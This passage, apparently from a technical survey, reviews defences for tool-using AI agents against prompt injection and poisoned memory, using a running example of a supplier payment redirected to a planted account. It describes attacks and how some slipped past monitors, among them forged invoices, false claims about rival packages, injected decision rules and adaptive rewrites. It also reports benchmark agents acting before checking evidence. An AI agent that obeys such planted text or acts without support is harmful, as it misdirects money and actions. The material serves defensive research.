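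But the rewriting would probably also keep a false account number. CausalArmor can therefore recover from many of its false alarms, but this doesn't help it detect a false value in a payment the user requested. Kim and colleagues warn against using it on its own and recommend combining it with other controls, including user confirmation of high-risk actions.

Ahad and colleagues point out that the work on Agent-Sentry also describes harmless runs in which every argument came from untrusted text, because the user had left so much to the agent. A monitor that checked only the sources of those arguments could not tell them from ones an attacker had planted.

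### Full and partial delegation

Before the audit appeared, AttriGuard (He et al.) had already excluded from its scope what it calls pure explicit delegation, in which the user lets text that an attacker can edit fully determine the action or the argument the attacker wants to control. Its example is a request to complete the to-do list in a file. Anyone who can edit the file can add an item, and the agent will carry it out because the user told it to. The item needs no persuasive wording, so a test for persuasive influence has nothing to detect.

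AttriGuard does aim to cover partial delegation. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The user has allowed the page to determine which of the two gets the email, but not to direct it to anyone else. To get the email sent to Carol, an attacker would have to use the page to push the agent beyond what the user asked, which the replay is supposed to detect.

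Inside the boundary, a test of influence also cannot catch someone who controls the page and rewrites it in French so that Bob receives the email. The page then has a decisive influence on the recipient, but the user gave it that influence. Whether the page's owner should have this power is a question about the user's request, and it can't be answered from a score.

The boundary depends on the argument, so a single request can contain both kinds of delegation. "Pay Alice the amount on her latest invoice" fully delegates the amount to the invoice, so AttriGuard does not try to stop an attacker who can edit the invoice from changing 480 euros to 4,800. The same request does not delegate the choice of account. But if the user had written "pay Alice's latest invoice as instructed on it", the invoice could reasonably determine the account as well, and AttriGuard would not try to prevent a payment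 to A-2 if the invoice listed that account.

In their main evaluation, He and colleagues removed 4 of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks because of this exclusion and a similar one for attacks that affect only written answers. That share is weak evidence about ordinary office work, where people often ask an agent to follow a document. AttriGuard's developers expect their method to weaken gradually as users delegate more, because an attacker then needs less additional influence to get the same result.

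A company can still protect a fully delegated argument, but only with a rule that does not depend on influence. In the payment case, the company's contract accepts only accounts from the directory, even if the user's wording seems to allow others. For the amount, the company could require a person to confirm any payment above a set limit.

### Using influence to choose what to examine

An influence score is most useful for finding the passage that changed a decision, so that a separate rule can determine whether the passage had permission to change it. For the account in Alice's payment, the two checks would combine like this:

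| What the agent did | Main influence on the account | Permission to settle the account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up A-1 in the directory | Directory | Yes | Allow |
| Looked up A-1 after reading and disregarding the note about A-2 | Directory | Yes | Allow |
| Took A-2 from the note | Note | No | Reject |
| Took A-1 from the invoice after the directory lookup failed | Invoice | No | Reject and repeat the lookup |

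The influence is equally strong in all four rows, and only the permission changes the result. In the last row, the gate rejects the account number even though it is correct.

For authority-bearing arguments, the gate should always check whether the recorded source of the value is permitted, even if that source has a low influence score. The old note and the supplier list both gave A-2, and each scored zero in the leave-one-out test, so a gate that examined only high-scoring passages would have checked neither. The permission check also takes less compute than influence scoring, because the gate only has to read a label and compare it with the contract.

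Influence scores add the most when outside text affects an action without supplying a value that a label could track, as with the email that claimed Alice would stop work today unless the company paid her invoice. Only a test that removes or weakens the email can show that it made the agent pay at once and skip the review. The monitor still needs a rule on whether an outside email may cancel a review, which most companies would not allow. If the user had asked the agent to pay immediately whenever a supplier threatened to stop work, the email would have had the same score, but skipping the review would have been authorized.

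## Checking that a source supports the action and may speak on its subject

A value can come from a permitted source and still not justify the action. Suppose Alice has sent two invoices, each for 480 euros, and the company has already paid the first. The agent opens only the first invoice and then pays the second. The amount happens to be right and came from an invoice that Alice sent, so a check of its origin finds nothing wrong. But the agent never saw the second invoice's total, and would still have paid 480 euros if that total had been 500.

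Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, count planted content as prompt injection when it is meant to influence a decision its source has no authority to determine. They treat a false claim on a subject the source may determine as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

In one example, an agent settles a buyer's complaint about a damaged item, and the user has named the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record lists an authorized refund of $899.99. A message from the buyer giving the refund as $1,074.99 is an attack because the order record determines the amount. If the user had asked only for the buyer's reason, a false account of the damage would be misinformation, but the buyer would still be the right source.

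### Evidence about the right invoice

Evidence for an action has to concern the current state of the thing the action affects. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *From Evidence to Action* with an agent that must refund a duplicate charge, C2. Before paying, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is still eligible for a refund, and how much it was. Reading $49.99 on another charge, C1, doesn't establish the amount of C2, even if both charges were $49.99.

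The researchers built SafeActBench, a set of 656 cases in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. For each action a, they list the requirements R(a), the facts an agent must establish first. The test is then

Supported(a) ⟺ every r in R(a) is established before a

During a run, the Evidence Ledger records each fact, the tool call that returned it, and the charge, person or document the fact describes. Ordinary code replays the run and checks the ledger against the list. This check does not read the model's reasoning, so it can show what evidence the agent had but not which evidence the model relied on.

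Lin and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each with two versions of the surrounding software. The ten combinations passed 37.7% to 67.2% of the cases. The table shows which steps between evidence and action failed.

| Type of case | Failure | Range across the ten combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent should investigate and then not act | It stopped before finishing the investigation | 21.7% to 62.9% |
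| One action | It acted before finishing the investigation (share of runs with an attempted action) | 37.0% to 66.9% |
| One action, after a finished investigation | The case still failed | 0% to 16.7% |
| Several actions in a row | It reached an action with a required fact missing | 12.1% to 80.3% |

GLM-5.2, run in its own developer's software, has the highest figure in every row except the third. The other models still acted too early in 37% to 50% of the runs in which they acted. A refund that turns out to be correct still counts as a failure if the agent had not checked the charge first, so these are not rates of harm.

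On 100 single-action cases, the agents were much better at judging an action than at preparing one. Given all the evidence and a proposed action, three combinations correctly approved it 95% to 99% of the time, but they succeeded only 28% to 52% of the time when they had to find the evidence and act themselves. Every proposed action was valid, which favours a model that approves readily. In a balanced test with valid, invalid and undecidable proposals, judging beat investigating by only 5 to 22 percentage points in five of the six combinations with complete data, and investigating did better in the sixth.

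Lin and colleagues also removed one decisive record from each of 43 cases and tested three of the cheaper models. The models acted less often than before, but still did so 46.5% to 53.5% of the time. If the directory lookup fails in Alice's payment, a similar agent might pay anyway, using whatever account number it has.

A company could use a ledger like this before each payment. For Alice, it would include the total on this invoice, whether the company has already paid it, and the directory's current account for this Alice. Somebody has to write these requirements, and people can disagree about them. Annotators who worked out the requirements for 120 cases without seeing the official ones agreed 95.8% of the time on whether the evidence supported the action, and 86.7% on whether the agent had established a particular requirement.

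*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a narrower gate for the first step. After the agent chooses a tool but before the tool runs, the gate finds the records that a name could refer to, checks whether the evidence shows which one is meant, and asks the user if it does not.

### How ARGUS looks for support

*ARGUS* doesn't use a hand-written list. Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) designed it for requests that the agent can't complete without reading something, such as "pay my latest electricity bill". A bill may contain a planted line asking for a second payment as a service charge. The second payment uses the same tool as the first and looks like part of the same task, so a list of permitted tools would allow it.

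ARGUS audits the run in these steps:

1. Before the agent reads anything, a model derives limits from the user's request. Later text may fill in missing details but can't change the type or scope of the task.
2. Each text the agent reads enters a graph, linked to the action that fetched it. A model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. It labels "per compliance policy" anomalous, for example, if the agent never looked up such a policy.
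3. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, a model traces each argument back to the passages that support it.
4. If any of those passages is anomalous, another check sees only the benign ones and decides whether they justify the action by themselves.
5. A last check compares the whole action with the limits from the first step.

If either of the last two checks fails, ARGUS blocks the action and gives the agent a hint about what to verify. It leaves anomalous passages in the context because deleting them all lowered utility in early tests.

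Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, their own benchmark, with GPT-4o-mini as both the agent and the auditor. AgentLure has 40 tasks, each paired with eight kinds of attack, for 320 attacked runs. ToolFilter restricts the agent to tools that the request seems to need, and DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan made from the request.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks | Utility under attack |
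|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| ToolFilter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

ARGUS gives the best balance in the table and uses only 1.24 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Under attack, however, the agent with ARGUS finished the user's task only about a third of the time (last column), slightly less often than with no defence. ARGUS therefore mostly prevents the harm but doesn't help the agent finish the task.

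The researchers also removed one part at a time.

| Part removed | Attack success rate | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 87.5% |
| Labels on passages | 25.0% | 95.0% |
| Tracing arguments to passages | 7.5% | 85.0% |
| Check that benign passages suffice | 11.2% | 90.0% |
| Limits from the user's request | 8.1% | 85.0% |

Without its labels, ARGUS lets attacks succeed almost as often as they do against the undefended agent. A model assigns those labels while reading the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to influence the labels through that text.

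To test this, the original attack writers revised their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS's prompts and how it had handled each attack. The success rate rose only to 5.9%, but each revised attack was tried only once. The rate rose most for attacks in messages from another agent, from 2.5% to 15.0%, probably because such messages normally contain claims about what somebody has already decided.

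ARGUS did far worse on long runs of real coding agents than on AgentLure. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected 479 multi-step attacks that had worked on Claude Code and Codex. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor's model, ARGUS caught 44% of the harmful actions in the Claude Code runs and 47% in the Codex runs, and it blocked 33% and 16% of the other actions. The researchers' own auditor caught 86% in both and blocked 6% and 8% of the other actions, though the benchmark may favour that auditor because they designed the two together.

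ARGUS also can't tell whether a document is genuine. In one of the rewritten attacks, a forged invoice was the agent's only source for an account number. The payment followed from the user's request and the invoice, and no other evidence contradicted it. Weng and colleagues recommend adding signed records, checks on the issuer and comparisons between records. In Alice's payment, the contract already does some of this by taking the account from the directory, but the amount still depends on the invoice alone.

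### When a correct memory lapses

Evidence that supports an action when the agent saves it can also stop supporting it later, even if nobody writes anything false. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) studies this with an agent that publishes software. The agent checks a library that uses a model signed with a certain key. The library passes, and the agent saves the result to avoid repeating the check. Weeks later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. That message names only the key, so when the user asks to publish the library, the agent retrieves the old result and nothing about the revocation.

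The rule for whether a version v passes at time t is

pass_t(v) = own_t(v) ∧ (pass_t(u) for every u that v rests on)

where own_t(v) is true if nothing is wrong with v itself. A failure therefore spreads to everything built on v, however many steps away. The agent can't work this out if the passages it retrieved contain only the end of the chain.

The researchers' system, Tether, adds one field to each saved verdict, listing the exact versions of the items it depends on. A model fills in the field when it saves the verdict, because it usually has the relevant documents in its context then. When the agent later recalls the verdict, ordinary code follows these links through the whole memory store. If any linked item has failed or has a newer version, the code returns the verdict as unsettled and the agent has to check again.

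MemLineage, described earlier, follows similar links to spread distrust from an outside source. Tether uses its links to pass along changes in the facts, even if the source is entirely trustworthy.

Wang and colleagues tested Tether on 720 simulated requests to publish objects such as software, research results and manufactured parts. The table covers the individual items in these requests, and its second column gives the share that the agent published even though something they depended on had failed.

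| What the agent remembers | Failing items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it checks every item | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, without links | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Facts managed by Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| A graph of facts over time (Graphiti) | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Facts, discarding every saved verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

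Tether needed 37% fewer verification calls than checking everything. A-Mem and Graphiti were fairly safe mainly because the agent didn't rely on them and rechecked most items. In a smaller test, the researchers told the agent to trust its memory, and it published 37% of such items with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti.

Tether's saving depends on a complete set of links. In the main test, the user stated what an item rested on in the same message that asked for the check, and the model recorded 99.8% of the links. In the smaller test, that information could arrive in a separate session. The share of failing items published rose from 0.6% to 9.4% when the information came before the check, and to 22.1% when it came afterwards. Weaker models also missed links and failures. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B writing the memories, the agent published 30% of failing items. The researchers advise that an agent check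 everything if its links may be incomplete and even one failing publication would be unacceptable.

A company should record a link when in doubt, because a missing link is dangerous, while a false one usually leads only to an extra check. Tether also errs toward extra checks by treating any newer version as a reason to check again, even when the old version still passes. This unnecessarily withdrew 9.6% of the valid verdicts.

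Another approach is to let a model edit or delete outdated memories. In *StaleBench* (2026), this performed best of the four methods compared when GLM-4.6 made the edits, although the store lost every version of 1.3% of the facts. A smaller model wrongly deleted more. Tether changes only how a verdict appears when the agent recalls it, so an error doesn't destroy the record.

Suppose the agent has saved the result "A-1 verified for Alice", based on a confirmation from her bank. If the bank later withdraws a batch of confirmations, its notice might list only reference numbers. If the saved result were linked to its confirmation's reference number, the software would mark the result as unsettled, and the agent would look Alice up again before paying. Without that link, the agent would find an accurate record of the original check but no sign that the bank had withdrawn its confirmation.

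### A false claim about a rival

In the cases so far, the source of the false or outdated evidence could properly report on its subject. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines a lawful source that makes claims about someone else. In its example, a user asks a coding agent to add a software package, and the agent finds two candidates in a public registry. The first package's latest release is 14 months newer than the second's, and it has 69 times as many weekly downloads. But the second package's publisher falsely claims in the package description that the first is frozen and that the second is its maintained successor, and the agent installs the second.

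The publisher has used its own account, has not broken into any system and has given no instructions. The researchers built 72 such cases from four package registries. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72, and GPT-OSS-120B chose it in 59.

Standing is a speaker's entitlement to make claims about a subject, whether or not the claims are true. A package's publisher has standing to describe that package but not to announce that a competitor has abandoned a different one. It may be impossible to tell from the registry whether work on the other package has stopped, but the registry records who owns each package. Louck and colleagues therefore propose checking the speaker's standing rather than whether the claim is true.

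They group defences by four questions.

| Question | Result for the false sentence |
|---|---|
| Origin: did the text come from a permitted source? | Yes. It came from the registry, under the publisher's real account. |
| Influence: did the text change the decision? | Yes, but descriptions are supposed to influence the choice of a package. |
| Alignment: does the action serve the user's goal? | Yes. The user asked for a package and got one. |
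| Standing: may this publisher make claims about that package? | No. |

The user named no package, so the origin rule in a contract like PACT's must either allow package names from the registry, including the attacker's, or block the task. Neither PACT nor AuthGraph covers harmful content from a permitted source.

Testing for influence can't distinguish the false sentence from an honest description, because both should affect the choice. When Louck and colleagues placed a check at this point, it flagged every attack and every honest case. AttriGuard, which looks for influence beyond what the user delegated, stopped only 7 of 131 attacks that otherwise succeeded.

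Alignment checks usually look for an instruction that conflicts with the user's goal. Task Shield, for example, extracts the instructions from a text and scores whether each contributes to that goal. It does not score the false sentence because the sentence contains no instruction.

### Why signatures and attribution don't help

A valid signature shows who published a package, but it doesn't authorize that publisher to describe a competitor's package. With a valid signature attached, the attack still succeeded in 69 of the 72 cases. In 36 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

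The researchers then rewrote every description as a quotation from its publisher, to tell the model who was speaking, and left the rest unchanged. The attack again succeeded in all 72 cases. The model repeated that the publisher had stated the claim, then reasoned as if the claim were established. This matches Liao and colleagues' finding that marking a statement as untrusted only partly reduces its effect.

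Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the attack's successes to 51 cases, but also changed 9.3% of the choices between honest packages. The most effective version kept the attacker's sentence and surrounded it with a note that it must not determine the choice. The attack then succeeded in three cases, where the model treated the note as a warning from the registry about the honest package and so gave the attacker's claim the registry's credibility.

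### How the standing check works

The check turns each claim in a description into four parts: the speaker s, the subject u, the property p and the value v. It allows the claim if

s = u, or s ∈ AUTHORITY(p)

where AUTHORITY(p) is the set of parties that the platform entitles to make claims about that property. In the example, the speaker is the second publisher, the subject is the first package, the property is its maintenance status and the value is "frozen". The speaker isn't the subject, and no registry lets one publisher declare the status of another's package, so the claim fails. The value plays no part in the decision.

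The comparison is simple code, but a model has to extract the claims from ordinary prose, and it can miss some or invent others. Louck and colleagues used GLM-5.3 for the extraction, separately from the model choosing the package. The check flagged all 72 attacks, but this alone is weak evidence that it works well, because the researchers wrote every attack as a claim about a competitor, which is what the check looks for.

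A more informative test used adversarial wording. An attacking model that knew how the check worked wrote 30 templates, and 27 of them got past it every time. The researchers then tried 29 of the templates on GPT-OSS-120B. The templates changed only 6 of 348 choices, because the wording that escaped the check was too vague to persuade. The check also flagged 89 of 90 attacks from a benchmark for shopping agents. The paper describes the benchmark as another group's work, but its reference list credits the benchmark to the paper's own three authors, so this isn't an independent test.

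When a claim fails, the software deletes the sentence that contains it and has the agent choose again. The table compares this with other defences on the 131 attacks that had succeeded against the two models, and on 348 choices that GPT-OSS-120B made between honest packages.

| Defence | Attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing check, then delete the sentence | 130 | 0 |
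| Standing check, then delete the whole description | 131 | 0 |
| Delete every description | 131 | 40 |
| AttriGuard | 7 | 24 |
| CaMeL, accepting only trusted package names | 131 | 348 |
| CaMeL, accepting names from the registry | 0 | 0 |

CaMeL's strict setting stops every attack because it refuses every request. The standing check changed no honest choices mainly because it flagged only 6 of 645 pairs of real listings (0.9%). At least two of those flags were errors in matching names, one of them caused by the word "limit" inside another package's name.

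### What deletion costs honest publishers

Louck and colleagues also ran deletion without the standing check to measure the drawbacks of deletion itself. A model looked for a sentence to remove in every honest pair, and removed something in 28 of 353 pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 70 for Gemini. They compared this with deleting every description in full.

| What the software deletes | Honest choices changed, GPT-OSS-120B | Honest choices changed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
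|---|---|---|
| One sentence, where the model finds one | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| The whole description | 12.7% | 21.0% |

Deleting one sentence changed 12 choices across the two models. The researchers read the new choices and judged four worse than the original, six neutral and two better. Deleting everything removes information an agent needs to choose well, so its higher rate of changed choices probably also means more bad ones.

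Affected publishers lose much more text than the average suggests. Where the software removed something, only 28% of the text remained for GPT-OSS-120B and 42% for Gemini, and in about half of the removed passages that the researchers read, publishers were describing their own packages. Running the standing check first prevents most of this loss, because the software then leaves nearly all listings unchanged. But two extraction models that flagged honest pairs at similar rates agreed on only two of the eight pairs that either one flagged, so a publisher who loses a sentence could reasonably object that another model would have kept it.

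A more serious problem is that the check also deletes true warnings, because a developer who reports a security flaw in someone else's package makes the same kind of claim as the attacker. The platform can prevent this by adding recognised security teams to AUTHORITY(p) for security reports, but the check would still delete warnings from teams the platform doesn't recognise.

The same attack's success rate also varied greatly across 13 other models. It succeeded in 50.7% of 840 decisions overall, ranging from 0 of 24 for GPT-5.5 to 63 of 72 for Mistral Nemo. Claude Opus 5 chose the attacker's package in 10 of 24 decisions, more often than several smaller models did, so a newer or larger model isn't necessarily safer. In 10.3% of the successful attacks, the model still chose the attacker's package after the sentence was deleted. In 6.6%, it did so even after the whole description was deleted,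 so the sentence didn't cause some of those choices.

### What the standing check lets through

A publisher can still make false claims about its own package. ToolHijacker, an attack that tunes the description of the attacker's tool until agents select it, passes the check because the speaker and the subject are the same. The one attack that survived sentence deletion in the main test included a second sentence about the attacker's own package, and that sentence passed for the same reason.

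Sellers may exaggerate even when no one is planning an attack. *Toolflation* (2026) studies markets in which AI agents write the descriptions of the tools they sell. Under one of the five seller models, the final descriptions contained several times as many unsupported claims about what a tool returns as the vendors' originals. The other four models' descriptions stayed close to the originals. Detecting such misinformation calls for independent evidence, which a buyer could get by running the tool and comparing its output with the description.

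In Alice's payment, checking standing would block another supplier's claim that Alice's firm has closed and that the payment should go to its successor. It would not stop Alice from inflating her own invoice. It would also pass a message from someone who has taken over her mailbox and writes that she now uses A-2, because the speaker appears to be Alice and the subject is her own account, but A-2 would still fail the check against the contract.

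The check also misses injected decision criteria, which are false rules for how to decide. *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026) describes such an attack on models that classify items, for example as spam or legitimate email. The attacker collects plausible criteria from labelled examples, picks some that the target email doesn't meet, and adds them to the email as if they were the rules for spotting spam. The user's instruction stays the same, but the model applies the wrong test. Such a rule makes no claim about any of the options, so the standing check has no subject to compare with the speaker.

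Zhang and colleagues include similar attacks in their refund example, where the buyer writes that policy requires adding a $175 repair cost to the refund. Across five models without a defence, false rules like this succeeded more often on average than direct orders. Their benchmark doesn't need to record which subjects each source may speak on, because the user names the source that settles each decision. A rule from any other source is therefore unauthorized, whatever it concerns.

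A payment contract could do the same by listing who may set payment rules. Suppose an outside email states that invoices under 500 euros need no review, and the agent skips the review of Alice's invoice. Under the contract, the email would not be a valid source for that rule, but the monitor would need an influence test to detect that the agent had followed the email.

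## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

Before a payment goes out, the monitor has to combine these checks into one verdict on the call. Some checks only read a label, while others run the model again, so the order affects the cost. A workable order for a single tool call is:

1. Which arguments bear authority? The tool's contract lists them.
2. Where did each value come from? The software follows labels and parent lists back through every memory to the original source.
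3. May that source settle this argument? The gate compares the source with the contract.
4. Did an unpermitted source change the result? The monitor re-runs the step without that source and compares the proposed actions.
5. Does the evidence support this action now? Code checks that the agent has established each required fact about the right invoice, and that nothing has since undermined it.
6. May the speaker make the claim? The software compares who made a claim with whom it concerns.

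If an authority-bearing value fails the permission check, the gate can reject the call at once, because no later check could make up for the failure. So the monitor needs to run the influence test only on calls whose values all pass, such as the payment that skipped a review.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay Alice 480 euros, to A-1 in one run and to A-2 in another.

| Question | The agent proposes A-1 | The agent proposes A-2 |
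|---|---|---|
| Which arguments bear authority? | Payee, account and amount | Payee, account and amount |
| Where did the account come from? | The directory's response in this run | A recalled note, which traces back to the outside email |
| May that source settle the account? | Yes | No, only the directory may |
| Did an unpermitted source change the result? | No, the agent still pays A-1 without the note | Yes, the agent pays A-1 without the note |
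| Does the evidence support this action now? | Yes, the entry is current and the invoice is unpaid | No, nothing confirms that Alice changed accounts |
| May the speaker make the claim? | Yes, the directory's maintainers set accounts | Only if the email came from Alice |
| Verdict | Allow | Reject A-2 and use the directory's account |

### Missing records and harm that builds up over several steps

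Sometimes the software can't answer one of these questions, so the monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) has three verdicts. It returns "unknown" if the record of how the action's inputs came about is incomplete, "violation" if the action's combined effect breaks the user's policy, and "allowed" otherwise.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A planted vendor note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are allowed, and the violation is visible only in the file's history. Tracing therefore also has to cover the content arguments of a tool call when the user has restricted what may leave the company.

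The monitor caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps. It caught 48 without the links that show which file came from which, and 16 without any accumulated history. When the researchers used it as a gate on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, forbidden effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, and completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120.

The gate blocked unknown cases as well as violations. When part of the log was missing, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and naming the missing evidence. For Alice's payment, an easier remedy is often available. If the note about A-2 has no recorded origin, the software can ignore it and look up the account again.

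### Choosing a response

The gate in MemLineage can allow a call, deny it, ask the user, remove untrusted text and let the agent retry, or replace one argument and retry. A payment system also needs a way to handle the memory that supplied a bad value. More than one response can apply to the same call.

| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every authority-bearing value has a permitted source and the other checks pass | A-1 from the directory |
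| Replace the value | A permitted source holds a value for the same argument | A-2 becomes A-1 |
| Ask the user | The open question is the user's to settle | The directory lists two people named Alice |
| Refuse | No permitted source has a value, or the user never asked for the action | The directory lookup fails; an email orders a second payment |
| Remove the passage | Outside text changed the agent's choice of action | An email leads the agent to skip a review |
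| Quarantine the memory and what derives from it | The bad value came from the memory store | The note, the weekly summary and the supplier list |

A question about Alice's new account should go to whoever maintains the directory. The user is the wrong person to ask about A-2 because the company's contract excludes account numbers from users.

### Replacing a value or removing a passage

Ouyang and Hou compared MemLineage's responses on six AgentDojo pairs, each combining a banking task with an attack, with GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent's model. They ran the pairs once with an ordinary agent and once with an agent they had set up to trust workflow records in tool results. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on one pair with the ordinary agent and on all six with the trusting one. Each of the responses below stopped every attack.

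| Response | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, trusting agent | Calls blocked, trusting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 |
| Remove untrusted text and retry | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 31 |
| Replace the value | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 |

Six pairs are too few to rank responses that differ by one task. The difference in blocked calls is clearer and arose because the model often repeated the rejected instruction after the gate had removed the text.

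In a scripted test, Ouyang and Hou mixed trusted records and untrusted text in 13 sensitive actions, including transfers, emails and file access. A gate that evaluated the context as a whole completed none of them. A gate that checked each argument and replaced bad values completed 9 and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values. It refused the action when only outside evidence existed.

Replacement works only when there is a trusted value to substitute. In the AgentDojo runs, the trusted bill details came from the benchmark's own answers, which stood in for a source such as a bank's authenticated invoice records. Alice's company has such a source for her account but not for the amount, so if the invoice is in doubt, the gate can only refuse or ask.

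Removing a passage suits a different problem, in which outside text gives the agent orders. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, present a system that does this in four steps (it is unrelated to Agent-Sentry):

1. When a tool returns text, AgentSentry runs the next step with a probe in place of the user's request. The probe asks whether the text is trying to control the agent and has the model quote the passages responsible.
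2. AgentSentry restores the user's request, removes the quoted passages and runs the step again. Nothing takes effect during these trial runs.
3. If the agent's proposed action disappears, AgentSentry deletes those passages from the live context and keeps the rest. It also watches for a gradual shift across three consecutive tool results.
4. The agent decides again. The new action goes ahead only if the policy allows the tool and each sensitive argument has support in the user's request, the software's own trusted state or the remaining text.

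None of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against AgentSentry with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen3-Max. To measure how much the repair contributed, the researchers tested a version that kept the detector but stopped the run instead of making the repair. Neither version let an attack through on 560 attacked office tasks with Qwen3-Max, but the agent completed 92.32% of the tasks with repair and 55.36% without it. AgentSentry roughly doubled the running time.

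Protection was weaker in longer runs, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. The researchers also built attacks aimed at AgentSentry's own mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry, and both presented a false recipient as ordinary data. Like the other defences that look for commands, AgentSentry would probably leave the note about A-2 in place, and could count it as support for paying A-2. Replacing the value is the better response to that note.

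### Quarantining a memory and what came from it

Rejecting A-2 protects this payment, but the note can still lead the agent to use the same account next month. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs an agent after someone has identified a faulty memory. The system follows recorded links from that memory to the claims, actions and later memories that used it. It deletes the faulty memory, sets aside later memories that have no other support, and re-runs only the steps that the corrected answer needs. An auditor can still see the memories that were set aside, but the agent can't retrieve them.

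They tested this with GPT-4o on 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The third column covers only the cases that each method repaired.

| Repair | Correct answer afterwards | Failure returned on reuse | Harmless memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole store | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
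| Let a model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Follow recorded links, re-run the necessary steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |
| Follow recorded links, re-run almost everything | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 |

For payments, the extra model calls in the last row are probably worth it, because a failure that comes back could send money to the wrong account.

These results provide little evidence about quarantining derived memories. The system set none aside in the 150 cases, because 141 of the 143 candidates appeared to have independent support. The test for support is lenient, since one unaffected source can be enough even if it supports only part of a memory. For example, if the supplier list took A-2 from the note and every other account from the directory, the list could pass as supported and A-2 would stay in it.

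The same difficulty arose with *memorywire* (2026), a format for recording memory operations. Provenance for each entry helped recovery more than anything else its developers measured, but no automatic method could remove a planted instruction from an otherwise legitimate memory without destroying the legitimate part. Its recovery tool holds such entries for a person to review. In *MemSecBench* (2026), agents passed the first repair check in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases. Only 62.5% passed the second, and the paper identifies preserving harmless memories as the main bottleneck.

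Quarantine should come before deletion. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, advises capturing the lineage before any repair, so that the repair doesn't erase the evidence. It also recommends that a repair report list the descendants and stores the repair covered, those nobody could reach, and any matching text that remains. Quarantine and repair don't reverse payments, so if the agent has already paid A-2, the company has to recover the money through the bank.

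### What a person has to see before consenting

A user asked "Pay Alice 480 euros?" would give the same answer whether the money went to A-1 or A-2. Hossain and colleagues tested how much the wording of such prompts matters. They assigned 80 volunteers to four prompt designs, 20 to each, and had each person decide on 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests broke the user's stated limits.

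| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more evidence. The gain from rearranging the same facts is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with each layout. Even with the best design, people approved almost a quarter of forbidden actions, so a person's approval can't replace the gate.

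Real approvals are probably less careful, because forbidden requests are rare and prompts are frequent. In a study of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A monitor should therefore prompt the user only when the answer could change the outcome. The system in *Options, Not Clicks* reused earlier approvals for calls within the same limits, which removed the prompt from 41.9% of calls.

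Suppose Alice's company requires a person to confirm every payment above 400 euros. For that person's consent to mean anything, the request has to show:

- the user's own words, "Pay Alice the amount on her latest invoice"
- the exact call, as the software recorded it: 480 euros to A-1 for this invoice, as an ordinary transfer
- the combined effect, including that the company has already paid Alice another invoice for 480 euros
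- the source of each value, with links to the invoice and the directory entry
- any gap, such as that nobody has confirmed the total with Alice outside email
- whether the company can reverse the payment, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making visible

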